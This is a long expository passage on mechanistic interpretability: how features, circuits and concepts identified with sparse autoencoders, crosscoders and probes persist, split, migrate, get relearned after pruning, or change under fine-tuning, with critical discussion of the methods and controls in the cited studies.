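A feature can also have two successors that both closely resemble it. Parfit discussed a similar case in people, where surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies, and each resulting person remembers the original life. They can't both be the original person, because they are not the same person as each other, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the psychological relation the original person has to each of them, rather than identity.

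When a feature splits, we could measure how much each successor inherits from it instead of asking which one is the original. One-to-one matching can't capture this because it continues the lineage through one successor and records the other as new, even if their correlations with the parent are 0.71 and 0.70. When two features merge, it has to end one of their lineages, even if the merged feature performs the functions of both.

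Lewis wanted to keep identity as what matters, so he held that two people were there all along and shared a body until the operation. If we count features the same way, the number in a network today can depend on what training does to it next month. Sometimes there may really have been two features before an apparent split, because the network already represented two properties separately and the SAE had too few features to distinguish them. Training a larger SAE on the earlier checkpoint would help show whether that was so.

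Splits do appear in networks that haven't changed at all. Peng and colleagues looked in the Gemini SAEs for a feature that fires on words beginning with "a", and measured how many of the words with each two-letter beginning it caught:

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

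In the middle row, separate features responded to most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of the general "a" feature. In the largest SAE, the general feature reappeared alongside the narrower ones. All three SAEs decomposed vectors from the same unchanged model, so the feature did not split or return in the model itself.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to how much room the SAE has for features. With room for only one, it learns a blend that fires for the whole family. With a little more room, it learns one feature for each member and mixes the general direction into each. With enough room, it can learn the general and specific features separately. The dip in the middle disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features per input as the largest ones, which suggests that the limit on features per input was the main cause.

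The "a" feature in the SAE with 2,048 features also shows how the criteria can disagree about a split. Its direction is still almost entirely the general "a" direction, so it counts as the old feature by that criterion, but its firing profile is much narrower. A researcher who saw this change between two checkpoints might report that training had made the feature more specialised.

### Features that change layer

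Some features seem to move through the network. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied a small 12-layer image classifier. They say a feature migrates when it becomes easiest to detect in a different layer as training proceeds.

To find a feature at another layer and point in training, they applied the SAE that had originally found it and checked whether the feature still ranked the images in a similar order. They also searched a separately trained SAE for the feature with the most similar ranking, and kept the higher of the two similarity scores. Using both methods helps because the old SAE can miss a feature whose direction has changed, and a new SAE may fail to learn the feature.

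Most of the migration was towards earlier layers and happened early in training. Where it was strongest, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. No more than 4% of the features from any starting point moved more than one layer towards the output.

These scores are weak evidence that the feature is the same each time. Järve and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its score was more than half of its best score elsewhere, so a feature whose best match was 0.4 needed only a score above 0.2. Several features could also share the same match. The results come from one small architecture and only the part of the model that summarises the whole image. They acknowledge that stronger claims would need repeated runs with different random seeds.

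Even if the matches are right, the word "migration" can mislead, because no weights move from layer 8 to layer 5. Layer 5 probably learns to compute something that the network previously computed in a later layer. Since each layer adds to a running vector, layer 8 may still carry the feature. The two layers then have features of the same type, judged by firing profile. If layer 8 stops carrying the feature, a researcher who matched features only within layers would see one feature disappear from layer 8 and a seemingly unrelated one appear in layer 5.

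### How much changes when only the autoencoder does

A mismatch between checkpoints means little until one knows how much two SAEs differ when only their random starting weights do.

Peng and colleagues trained a second SAE at each of three sizes on the Gemini vectors, changing only the random seed. They matched directions using their usual cosine threshold of 0.7.

| Features in the SAE | Features with a match | Share |
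|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The number of matches rises with the size of the SAE, but the share of features with a match falls. At the largest size, nearly half of the features have no counterpart, even though the model is the same. Raising the number of features that can be active at once from 64 to 128 gave a similar share at that size, 50.3%. These figures come from one embedding model and one extra seed per size, so they may not hold for a language model's internal layers.

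In an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found less overlap. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained from different random seeds on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE decomposes a network's activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

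The result also depends on how the researcher trains the SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, and about 56% when 128 could. With 256 active features, almost none were stable. In the first two settings, stability rose considerably with more training. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on roughly a quarter of a million activations or fewer, so their features may vary a good deal between seeds. When they repeated the analysis from other random starting points, the number of carriers changed by no more than 12%, but this doesn't show that the carriers were the same features each time.

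Failures to match features add up over successive steps. If every feature had an 87.0% chance of finding a partner at each step, independently of the others, only about half of all lineages would survive five steps, even if the network never changed. If the chance were 54.5%, only about 5% would survive.

Some features are much more reliable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text. But different SAEs often divide the same subspace differently, so the network may still represent the same information when an unstable feature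 has no match at the next checkpoint.

Features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find easily are more likely to have long lineages. Peng and colleagues found that features active on more inputs were more likely to have a match in every larger SAE. Stecher and colleagues found that features that fired broadly at step 1,000 were the most likely to become carriers. They suggest that training selects broad features early and builds on them. Broad features may also appear to last longer because SAEs recover them more reliably, and the lineages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

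An SAE can also fail. In the last layer of the 160-million-parameter model, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. Training the SAE for ten times as long didn't bring them back. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer's activations had collapsed into a few dimensions, which their type of SAE could not represent well. By the end of training, replacing that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. Most of the lineages in that layer ended, but this is poor evidence that the model had lost the features.

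The remedy is to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and match their features using the same rule and threshold used between checkpoints. If, for example, 55% of features match within a checkpoint and 50% match between checkpoints, the 50% is close to what we would expect if training had changed nothing. Peng's percentages can't serve as this baseline for the Pythia study, because they come from comparing feature directions with a threshold of 0.7, while the Pythia lineages come from comparing firing profiles with a threshold of 0.5.

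Some researchers avoid matching independent SAEs. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses a series of SAEs, each starting from the previous one's weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains one dictionary across many checkpoints of Pythia-160M, for the weights that turn the model's final vector into next-token scores. Each feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint, although each checkpoint has its own weights for reading and writing it. SAEs trained separately at each checkpoint needed far more active features and had no shared numbering, while one trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. Researchers also train joint dictionaries for two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning.

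These methods remove much of the variation between seeds within a series, but they do it by building continuity into the tool. An SAE that starts from its predecessor's weights is likely to keep a feature in the same slot even if the network has begun to use something slightly different. With a shared dictionary, feature 500 is the same entry by design, so a researcher still has to compare its firing profile and effects across checkpoints to learn whether anything else about it has stayed the same.

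## Relearning after pruning

After a researcher prunes the components that carried a feature, any feature that appears during retraining must be in other components. The researcher then has to ask where it came from as well as how closely it resembles the original.

### How training rebuilds a lost behaviour

While the original components work, gradient descent barely adjusts others that could replace them. Deleting the originals brings the error back, and training then adjusts any surviving weight that could reduce it.

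The two-unit circuit whose backup reads the cue q is a simple example. Suppose the right answer is p, A is permanently deleted, and B = ReLU(wp + vq), with w = 0 and v = 1 at first. If η is the learning rate, each example on which B is active changes the weights by

change in w = η(p − B)p

change in v = η(p − B)q

When both cues are on, B is correctly 1, so the weights don't change. When only q is on, B is 1 but should be 0, so v falls. B is then slightly too low when both cues are on, so both weights rise. Once w is above zero, examples with only p on raise it further. Training ends with w = 1 and v = 0, so B responds to p, as A did.

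Before any retraining, B was already right on 95% of inputs, because the cues agree on those inputs. Only the other 5% train it to switch cues. If retraining stopped early, B's outputs would be nearly normal even though it still relied mostly on q.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested relearning after pruning in three small, older language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2). They fine-tuned each model to label names in news text as people, places, organisations or other entities. They then ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task for up to eight epochs (passes through the training data).

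The table gives average F1 scores for the whole labelling task. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
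| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs of retraining. But its performance had collapsed on people and organisations as well as places, so the pruning removed far more than the concept of a place. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, which suggests that the ranking missed the neurons most important to this model's performance. The retraining data also contained about 7,000 labelled place names, enough to teach the concept from scratch.

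Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved towards earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the highly ranked neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift, from the last layer to the one before it. In GPT-2, the highly ranked neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

I'd trust the recovery more than the relocation.

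The score is a rank, so some neurons come out near the top in any network, however well it represents places. Pruning removed roughly three-quarters of DistilBERT's last layer, leaving the neurons that had responded least to place names. In a random sample of surviving neurons, those in the last layer still scored highest, so the concept seems to have spread among the neurons remaining there rather than left the layer.

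The two DistilGPT2 experiments also differed before any pruning. The last layer held 26% of the highly ranked neurons in one and 7% in the other. This difference may come from fine-tuning the same model twice, in which case pruning might not be the cause of the later shift. There may also be an error in one of the tables.

The words that activate single neurons are more direct evidence. In the intact DistilBERT, neuron 4148 responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were a mixture of old and new: "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Another neuron went from surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson" to place names such as "Congo" and "Delhi".

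Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept because they already represented something similar, but the evidence is mixed. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar top words whether or not they ranked highly for place names, and the researchers warn against drawing a firm link.

### Later evidence on damage and relocation

Mechanisms also move in undamaged networks during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, through the training of three models of about a billion parameters. The heads that first did this and those that did it at the end overlapped by only about a third. To show that pruning caused a concept to relocate, researchers therefore need to compare the pruned network with an unpruned copy trained for just as long.

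A network can also lose a behaviour while the mechanism behind it remains. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) pruned 30% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 and left all 26 heads of the name circuit structurally intact. In layer 1, the error of an SAE trained on the original model rose more than 350-fold. The paper's explanation is that pruning corrupted the information about words that the name mover heads read. If so, retraining could restore the behaviour by repairing the inputs, and the original heads would work again. The SAE error alone can't confirm that explanation, since it shows that the activations changed but not which information they lost.

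### Corrupting and restoring the name circuit

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 name-task sentences with wrong endings, then again on sentences with correct endings. They did not delete any part of the network.

In one version, a random name replaced "Mary" as the answer. After three epochs, the logit for "Mary" was only slightly higher than the logit for "Elizabeth" (21.70 against 21.40). Name mover 9.9 had stopped copying the correct name, and the S-inhibition heads steered attention away from both names in the prompt. In another version, the answer was "John", the repeated name. After five epochs, the average margin for the correct name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Head 9.9 promoted "John", and the negative name movers suppressed "John" instead of "Mary".

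Retraining on correct sentences restored the performance, and Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the model re-formed its original mechanisms. They reached this conclusion by searching for the circuit again, using much the same methods as Wang's team. They also plotted each head's attention to a name against how strongly the head's output promoted that name. After retraining, the plot for head 9.9 resembled the original but showed a stronger effect.

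The circuits found after retraining had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. Faithfulness here measures the share of the retrained model's margin that its circuit can reproduce, so a completely different circuit from the original could score just as well. The evidence that the mechanism is the same is that heads from the original circuit do the same jobs as before. The new circuits also contained some extra heads, but fine-tuning an undamaged model on the task adds heads too.

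Attention patterns alone would be weak evidence. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that ablating some heads in one model hurt accuracy before those heads had developed their characteristic attention pattern, while some heads in another model had the pattern before ablating them hurt accuracy. Chhabra and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they also measured what the heads output and how ablating the heads affected the model.

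A second task gave a similar result. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with a later year, and fine-tuning on earlier years reversed this. Head 9.1 dropped out of the task's circuit and returned after retraining on clean data.

In both tasks every original component was still available, so retraining repaired the mechanism in place. Some of the mechanism may never have been lost, since in the version with "John" as the answer, head 9.9 still promoted a name from the prompt, though the wrong one. Retraining may mostly have had to redirect that head.

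### Amplified, rebuilt or replaced

Retraining after pruning might amplify a surviving trace of the old feature, rebuild the feature from related ones, or find a new solution that gives the same outputs. All three can produce the same score, and a real recovery may combine them.

To check whether a trace of a feature survives, researchers need to examine the damaged network before retraining it. One good test is whether a change too small to contain the feature can restore it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, ran this test on a small autoencoder that represented features A and B as opposite directions along one axis. They trained the output to stop reporting B while holding the internal representation fixed. The output's score for telling inputs with B from inputs without B fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised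 the score to 0.815. Since one number can't encode B, the network must still have contained the signal.

They also checked inputs without B. A different patch, which scored 0.159, increased the B output, but mostly in the wrong cases. A researcher who tested only inputs containing B could have mistaken this increase for recovery.

When Samanta and colleagues also trained the representation, at the same rate as the output, B's contribution to the representation shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave 0.501. Elsewhere they found that more flexible predictors could still detect some information about B, so even this failure doesn't prove that the trace was gone.

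If training rebuilds a feature from related ones, the components that later carry it should have responded to something similar beforehand. The neuron that went from surnames to places fits this prediction. A stronger test would be to remove the related features before retraining and see whether recovery slows down. Without that test, we can't rule out that the surname neuron might have just been available to hold the new feature and contributed nothing to learning it.

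Inputs on which the old and new computations give different outputs reveal a new solution. Suppose a retrained model labels "Delhi" as a place only because "in" comes before it. It could do well on ordinary news text, but it would fail on a bare list of cities and might label "Peterson" as a place in "we believe in Peterson". For B in the two-unit circuit, switching p and q separately also reveals the difference.

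A network sometimes recovers its outputs but only part of its internal organisation. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a model that lost subject-verb agreement during training and learned it again, but training ended before the mechanism became concentrated in a few neurons, as it had been before. The relearned mechanism is not necessarily a new algorithm, since the same steps can run on more neurons.

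### Relearning speed and its controls

To judge whether a pruned network relearns a concept quickly, we have to compare it with a network that never had the concept. This comparison matters because researchers often take fast recovery as a sign that a trace of the concept survived.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made this comparison with speech recognition models. They trained models on German and then switched them entirely to French. German accuracy fell to 25.9%, about what the decoder achieved with shuffled audio. When training on German resumed, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French.

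Models that had started with English served as a comparison, because learning any earlier language might have helped. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than the English-first models. Given their overall saving of 14%, an early start in English saved less than 2%, so nearly all the advantage came from German. Exchanging the earliest layers with those of a French-only model shrank the advantage most, which indicates that much of the trace was in those layers. The German-first models still had to do most of the relearning, so the trace was far from a complete knowledge of German.

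Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because a network can be slow to relearn something it still represents. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then on sentences using only half the rules. When they brought back the full grammar, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them, but only if its internal representations had survived. Even then, it relearned the lowest level more slowly than a new network did, because training first had to undo the suppression. These timings come from a single run.

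Relearning speed can also be too coarse a measure. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorised secret out of a model and then trained the model on that secret. The secret came back in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed, but the unedited model also took two. A probe was more informative, since it could still read the secret perfectly after the edit.

There is a neater test for separate facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained models on 10% or 30% of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on the rest. The models could again recall many of these facts, which were not in the retraining data, so they must have kept something about them. The test works less well for a general concept, because any network that learns from some place names should recognise others.

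The retraining data also affects recovery. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended more on whether the new sentences were structured like the forgotten ones than on whether they shared a topic. The pruned network and the comparison network should therefore be trained on the same data.

### Whether the relocated concept is the same

Suppose DistilBERT represents places again after retraining. If we identify neurons by their location, the surviving neurons are different from the pruned ones, however much the model is retrained.

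Comparing a feature's old and new directions in the pruned layer can understate how well the feature has recovered. If the pruned neurons stay silent, the new direction has zeros in their positions, so its cosine with the old direction can't exceed √s, where s is the share of the old direction's squared length that lay on surviving neurons. If s is 0.2, the limit is about 0.45, and even a perfectly recovered concept would fail a threshold of 0.5. The vector that a later layer receives could still match the old one, so it is better to make the comparison there.

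Comparing firing profiles suits this case, as long as researchers compare features and not just neurons. Neuron 4148 would match a "place" feature poorly because it also responds to "Bronze", but a combination of several such neurons might match it well. To compare causal roles, a researcher would ablate that combination, check whether the model stops labelling places but still labels people, and compare the effects with those of ablation in the original model.

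Whether the algorithm is the same depends, again, on how we describe the step. "Label places" still applies if the score is maintained, but "recognise known place names" must also hold for the list of cities.

Lineage distinguishes a trace of the old feature that was amplified after pruning from a feature that was rebuilt. The trace has existed continuously since before the pruning, whereas the rebuilt feature might have developed from one that represented surnames. In neither case did the pruned neurons develop into the new ones. But if the old feature was spread over both pruned and surviving neurons, its lineage could continue through the surviving ones.

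### What "removed" can mean

In the weakest sense, removing a concept means deleting the components that a search associated with it. Lo and colleagues removed concepts in this sense, and that remains true after retraining. A developer might also mean that the model no longer shows the behaviour, which is a claim about the present model and the tests it has failed. The claim that the model no longer represents the concept is stronger and requires searching the whole network with more than one kind of probe.

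The strongest claim about removing a concept is that the edited model can relearn it no more easily than a model that never had it could learn it. *UNO* (2025) tested this in image generators by training comparison models without the forgotten class. After brief relearning, the edited models produced fewer of the forgotten handwritten digits than the comparison models did, but more of the forgotten kind of face. A method can therefore pass on one dataset and fail on another. Even a pass is ambiguous, because a model that strongly suppresses a digit may still represent it but be slow to produce it again. The paper has no such result for ImageNet, its largest dataset, because training a comparison model from scratch would have taken too much compute.

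## What fine-tuning preserves and what it changes

Fine-tuning usually starts from a working network with all its components intact, so there is no damage to repair. If the network then improves at a task, it may be using an old mechanism, an extended version of it, or a new one. Researchers have studied both circuits and features to find out which.

### The same circuit, working better

In one test, a language model reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on for seven boxes, then has to complete "Box F contains the". *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses this task to compare Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained further on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. FLoat's training changed all of its weights, while Goat's only added small matrices to them (low-rank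 adaptation, or LoRA). Both arithmetic models became much better at the task, even though none of the further training involved boxes.

The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then kept the same heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, original 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
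|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, and guessing among the boxes would score 14%. We can learn little about improvement from Vicuna's high faithfulness, because Vicuna barely improved. Goat is more informative because it gained 16 points. Its old heads alone do better than the whole of Llama-7B, so they must have improved in place or received better input, but they account for only 7 of those points. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72, so more than half of each circuit is new, judged by location.

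Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism the same because of what the heads do. To find out what a head passes on, they copied its output from one prompt into the model's run on another. For example, the model's own prompt might list a document, a pot and a cross, each in its own box, and contain a question about the first box. The copied output comes from a prompt that lists a book, a cup and a computer, with a question about the third box. If the head passes on the object, the model should answer "computer". If it passes on the object's place in the list, the model should answer "cross", the third object in its own prompt.

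Most heads in the middle of the circuit passed on the position in the list. The last group, the value fetchers, used that position to look up the object. The groups did the same jobs in all four models, and the extra heads in Goat and FLoat did these jobs too.

To find the source of the improvement, the researchers ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and its fine-tuned version, then copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Llama-7B's later layers could not have used the copied vectors if fine-tuning had changed the directions these heads write along.

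This is weaker evidence that the value fetchers themselves improved. They come last in the circuit, so their outputs include any improvement in the earlier steps. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably. The copied heads came from the larger circuits, so they may include some that Llama-7B's own circuit lacked.

### Tasks the model could not do before

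Llama-7B could already track boxes far better than chance before fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead studies tasks on which the models did poorly at first and fine-tuning made a large difference. The five tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on each task using LoRA and searched for the task's circuit at successive checkpoints.

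The method scores each edge, or connection between two components, by estimating how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, then keeps the highest-scoring 5%. On most tasks, the resulting circuits had faithfulness above 80% at every stage, even before fine-tuning.

To measure change, they counted how many edges entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, averaged this over n steps, and divided by the number of edges in the first circuit:

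change rate = (1/n) Σ (edges changed at each step) / (edges in the first circuit)

They did the same for nodes, the components themselves. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections, whereas earlier studies had found that it only added some components.

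Part of this gap between edges and nodes comes from how the circuits are defined. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces nine of them, the head is still in the circuit. Any shift in the edge scores, including random noise, would tend to change edges more than nodes.

The rate also counts changes that later reverse. If ten of a hundred edges drop out at one checkpoint, return at the next, and keep alternating, the rate is 10% even if the final circuit is the same as the first. Repeating the circuit search on the same checkpoint with new prompts would show how much of the measured change is noise.

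Wang, Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute their disagreement with the earlier work to the choice of task. A model that gets 66% of the box questions right already has a mechanism for tracking boxes, which fine-tuning can improve, whereas a model that gets most sums wrong has at best a poor mechanism for doing sums. The search still finds a faithful circuit in the second model, but that circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Comparing it with the circuit found after fine-tuning largely means comparing the parts that produced wrong answers with the parts that produce right ones, so large changes would not show that fine-tuning had replaced a working mechanism.

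Prakash's team examined models fine-tuned on other material, while Wang and Hu's team fine-tuned on the task itself. The studies also used different search methods and model sizes, and Prakash's team compared heads rather than edges. Both studies found that most of the original components remained in use. Applying one search method to both kinds of task in a single model would distinguish between these explanations.

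Edges matter for identity because a head can stay in the circuit but take its input from different heads. This changes its causes, as happened with unit B when it took its input from the second cue. So even a complete overlap in components would not show whether their causal roles are the same.

### Old directions that fire on new inputs

An SAE trained on a base model often works well on the chat model fine-tuned from it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that this is because the features remain relevant but become active on different inputs, rather than because the two models have similar activations, which is the usual explanation. They found that base-model SAEs reconstructed both models' activations about equally well, even though the activations differed systematically. In the chat model, some of the SAE's features had come to fire on harmful instructions,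 and interventions confirmed that these features help cause refusals.

Galichin and colleagues describe this as recombining existing concepts rather than learning new ones. The feature direction has clearly survived. But if a direction used to mark one property and now marks harmful instructions, the network represents a different property along it, and the direction carries a different feature if features are identified by firing profile. Using one fixed SAE for both models means identifying features by direction instead, because each SAE entry keeps its direction whatever it fires on.

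Good reconstruction is also limited evidence that fine-tuning taught the model nothing new. An SAE with thousands of directions can approximate a new one by combining several old ones, and a new feature that is rarely active would add very little to the average error.

### Similar activations, different features

Even when two activation vectors are nearly parallel, an SAE may decompose them into quite different features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers, on four tasks. He passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same frozen SAE, so differences between SAE seeds can't affect the comparison. The table gives average cosine similarities for three of the tasks after 2,000 training examples, using SAEs with 262,144 features.

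| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, SAE features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask a substantial change in what the model represents. Simple geometry shows how this could happen. Suppose every activation vector contains a constant part of length 10, which carries no information about the input, and a perpendicular part of length 3 that contains the features. If fine-tuning turns the second part by 60 degrees, its own cosine falls to 0.5, but the cosine of the whole vector is

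(10² + 3² × 0.5) / (10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96

The cosine similarities between activations for unrelated words in the original model would show how much of the 0.96 comes from a constant part like this. If they are also high, the 0.96 is not evidence of stability.

However, the SAE figures may exaggerate the change. Each feature in this type of SAE outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 reduces the output from 1.05 to 0. Chopra could check how much this matters by adding random noise of the same size as the change from fine-tuning to the original activations and measuring how far the SAE cosines fall.

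He also reports that safety training is unusual in disrupting features mainly in early layers, with 30 flipped features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But he counted only the ten most affected features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so the figures reflect three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the cosines in the table, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

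### Probes that still work

A developer who monitors a model with a probe needs to know whether the probe still works after an update. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* on DINOv3, a general image model, and a version fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas. At each layer, they trained a separate linear probe on each model to distinguish males from females.

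The original and fine-tuned models separated male from female gorillas about equally well, so fine-tuning did not create this feature. The fine-tuned model's best score on unfamiliar gorillas was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last.

Nolting and colleagues applied each probe directly to the other model's activations. Despite the low cosine between the probes, each performed well through most of the layers, and performance dropped only near the output. Probes for age gave a similar result overall, although in the middle layers they transferred better in one direction than in the other.

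The two findings are compatible because a probe's direction can differ from the feature's direction. Suppose a layer records sex in two numbers that are always equal. One probe might read only the first number and another only the second. Their directions would be perpendicular, but each probe would be perfectly accurate wherever the other is.

The gorilla probes could easily have differed in this way, because they separated the training images perfectly in a 768-dimensional space, where many other directions would probably have done so too. Training two probes on different gorillas within one model would show how low the cosine between probes can go without fine-tuning.

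Successful transfer is better evidence than a high cosine that a monitor will keep working, but the score used here depends only on how the probe ranks the images. If fine-tuning adds the same amount to every reading, the ranking stays the same and so does the score, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off might now classify every gorilla as male.

Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model uses the feature. When they pushed its activations towards the opposite sex, the closest match for 24% of the images switched to a gorilla of that sex, compared with less than 4% when they pushed in random directions. This shows that the feature has a causal role after fine-tuning, but showing that the role is the same as before would require a similar intervention on the original model.

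### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a type of SAE that learns a shared list of features for two models. For a base model and a chat model, it approximates both activations on the same input:

base activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

chat activation ≈ b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

The constants b and b′ and the directions d and d′ can differ between the models, but each feature has a single strength, f, that applies to both. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, it contributes nothing there, and researchers have taken such "chat-only" features to be concepts that fine-tuning introduced. The usual score compares the lengths of the two directions:

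score = ½ [1 + (|d′| − |d|) / max(|d|, |d′|)]

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify features above 0.9 as chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. They find two ways that the original method of training crosscoders can make a shared feature look new.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. To keep few features active, the original method adds a penalty proportional to f(|d| + |d′|), which also pushes the directions to be shorter. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. For a true contribution c, the crosscoder chooses the value x that minimises

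(c − x)² + λx

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is x = c − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. If λ is 0.8, the contribution falls from 1 to 0.6 in the chat model and from 0.4 to 0 in the base model. The score should have been 0.8, but it comes out as 1, and a feature that was merely weaker in the base model now appears to be absent from it.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept with a chat-only feature in the chat model and with different features in the base model. In the simplest case, it learns two copies of one feature, one for each model. If the feature has strength 1 and its direction has length 1 in both models, the penalty for a shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for two copies is also 2 (1 × 1 + 1 × 1), so it doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only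 features with a cosine of 1.

They developed a test called Latent Scaling to detect both problems. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the factor β by which to scale its contribution to best fit the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They then repeat the test separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. The cause is shrinkage if the feature shows up in the missed part of the base model's activations, and decoupling if it shows up in the reconstructed part.

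In crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed this test, while most of those from a crosscoder using BatchTopK passed. BatchTopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active across a batch of inputs. It has no penalty on length that could cause complete shrinkage, and it discourages decoupling because two copies of a feature use up two of those places.

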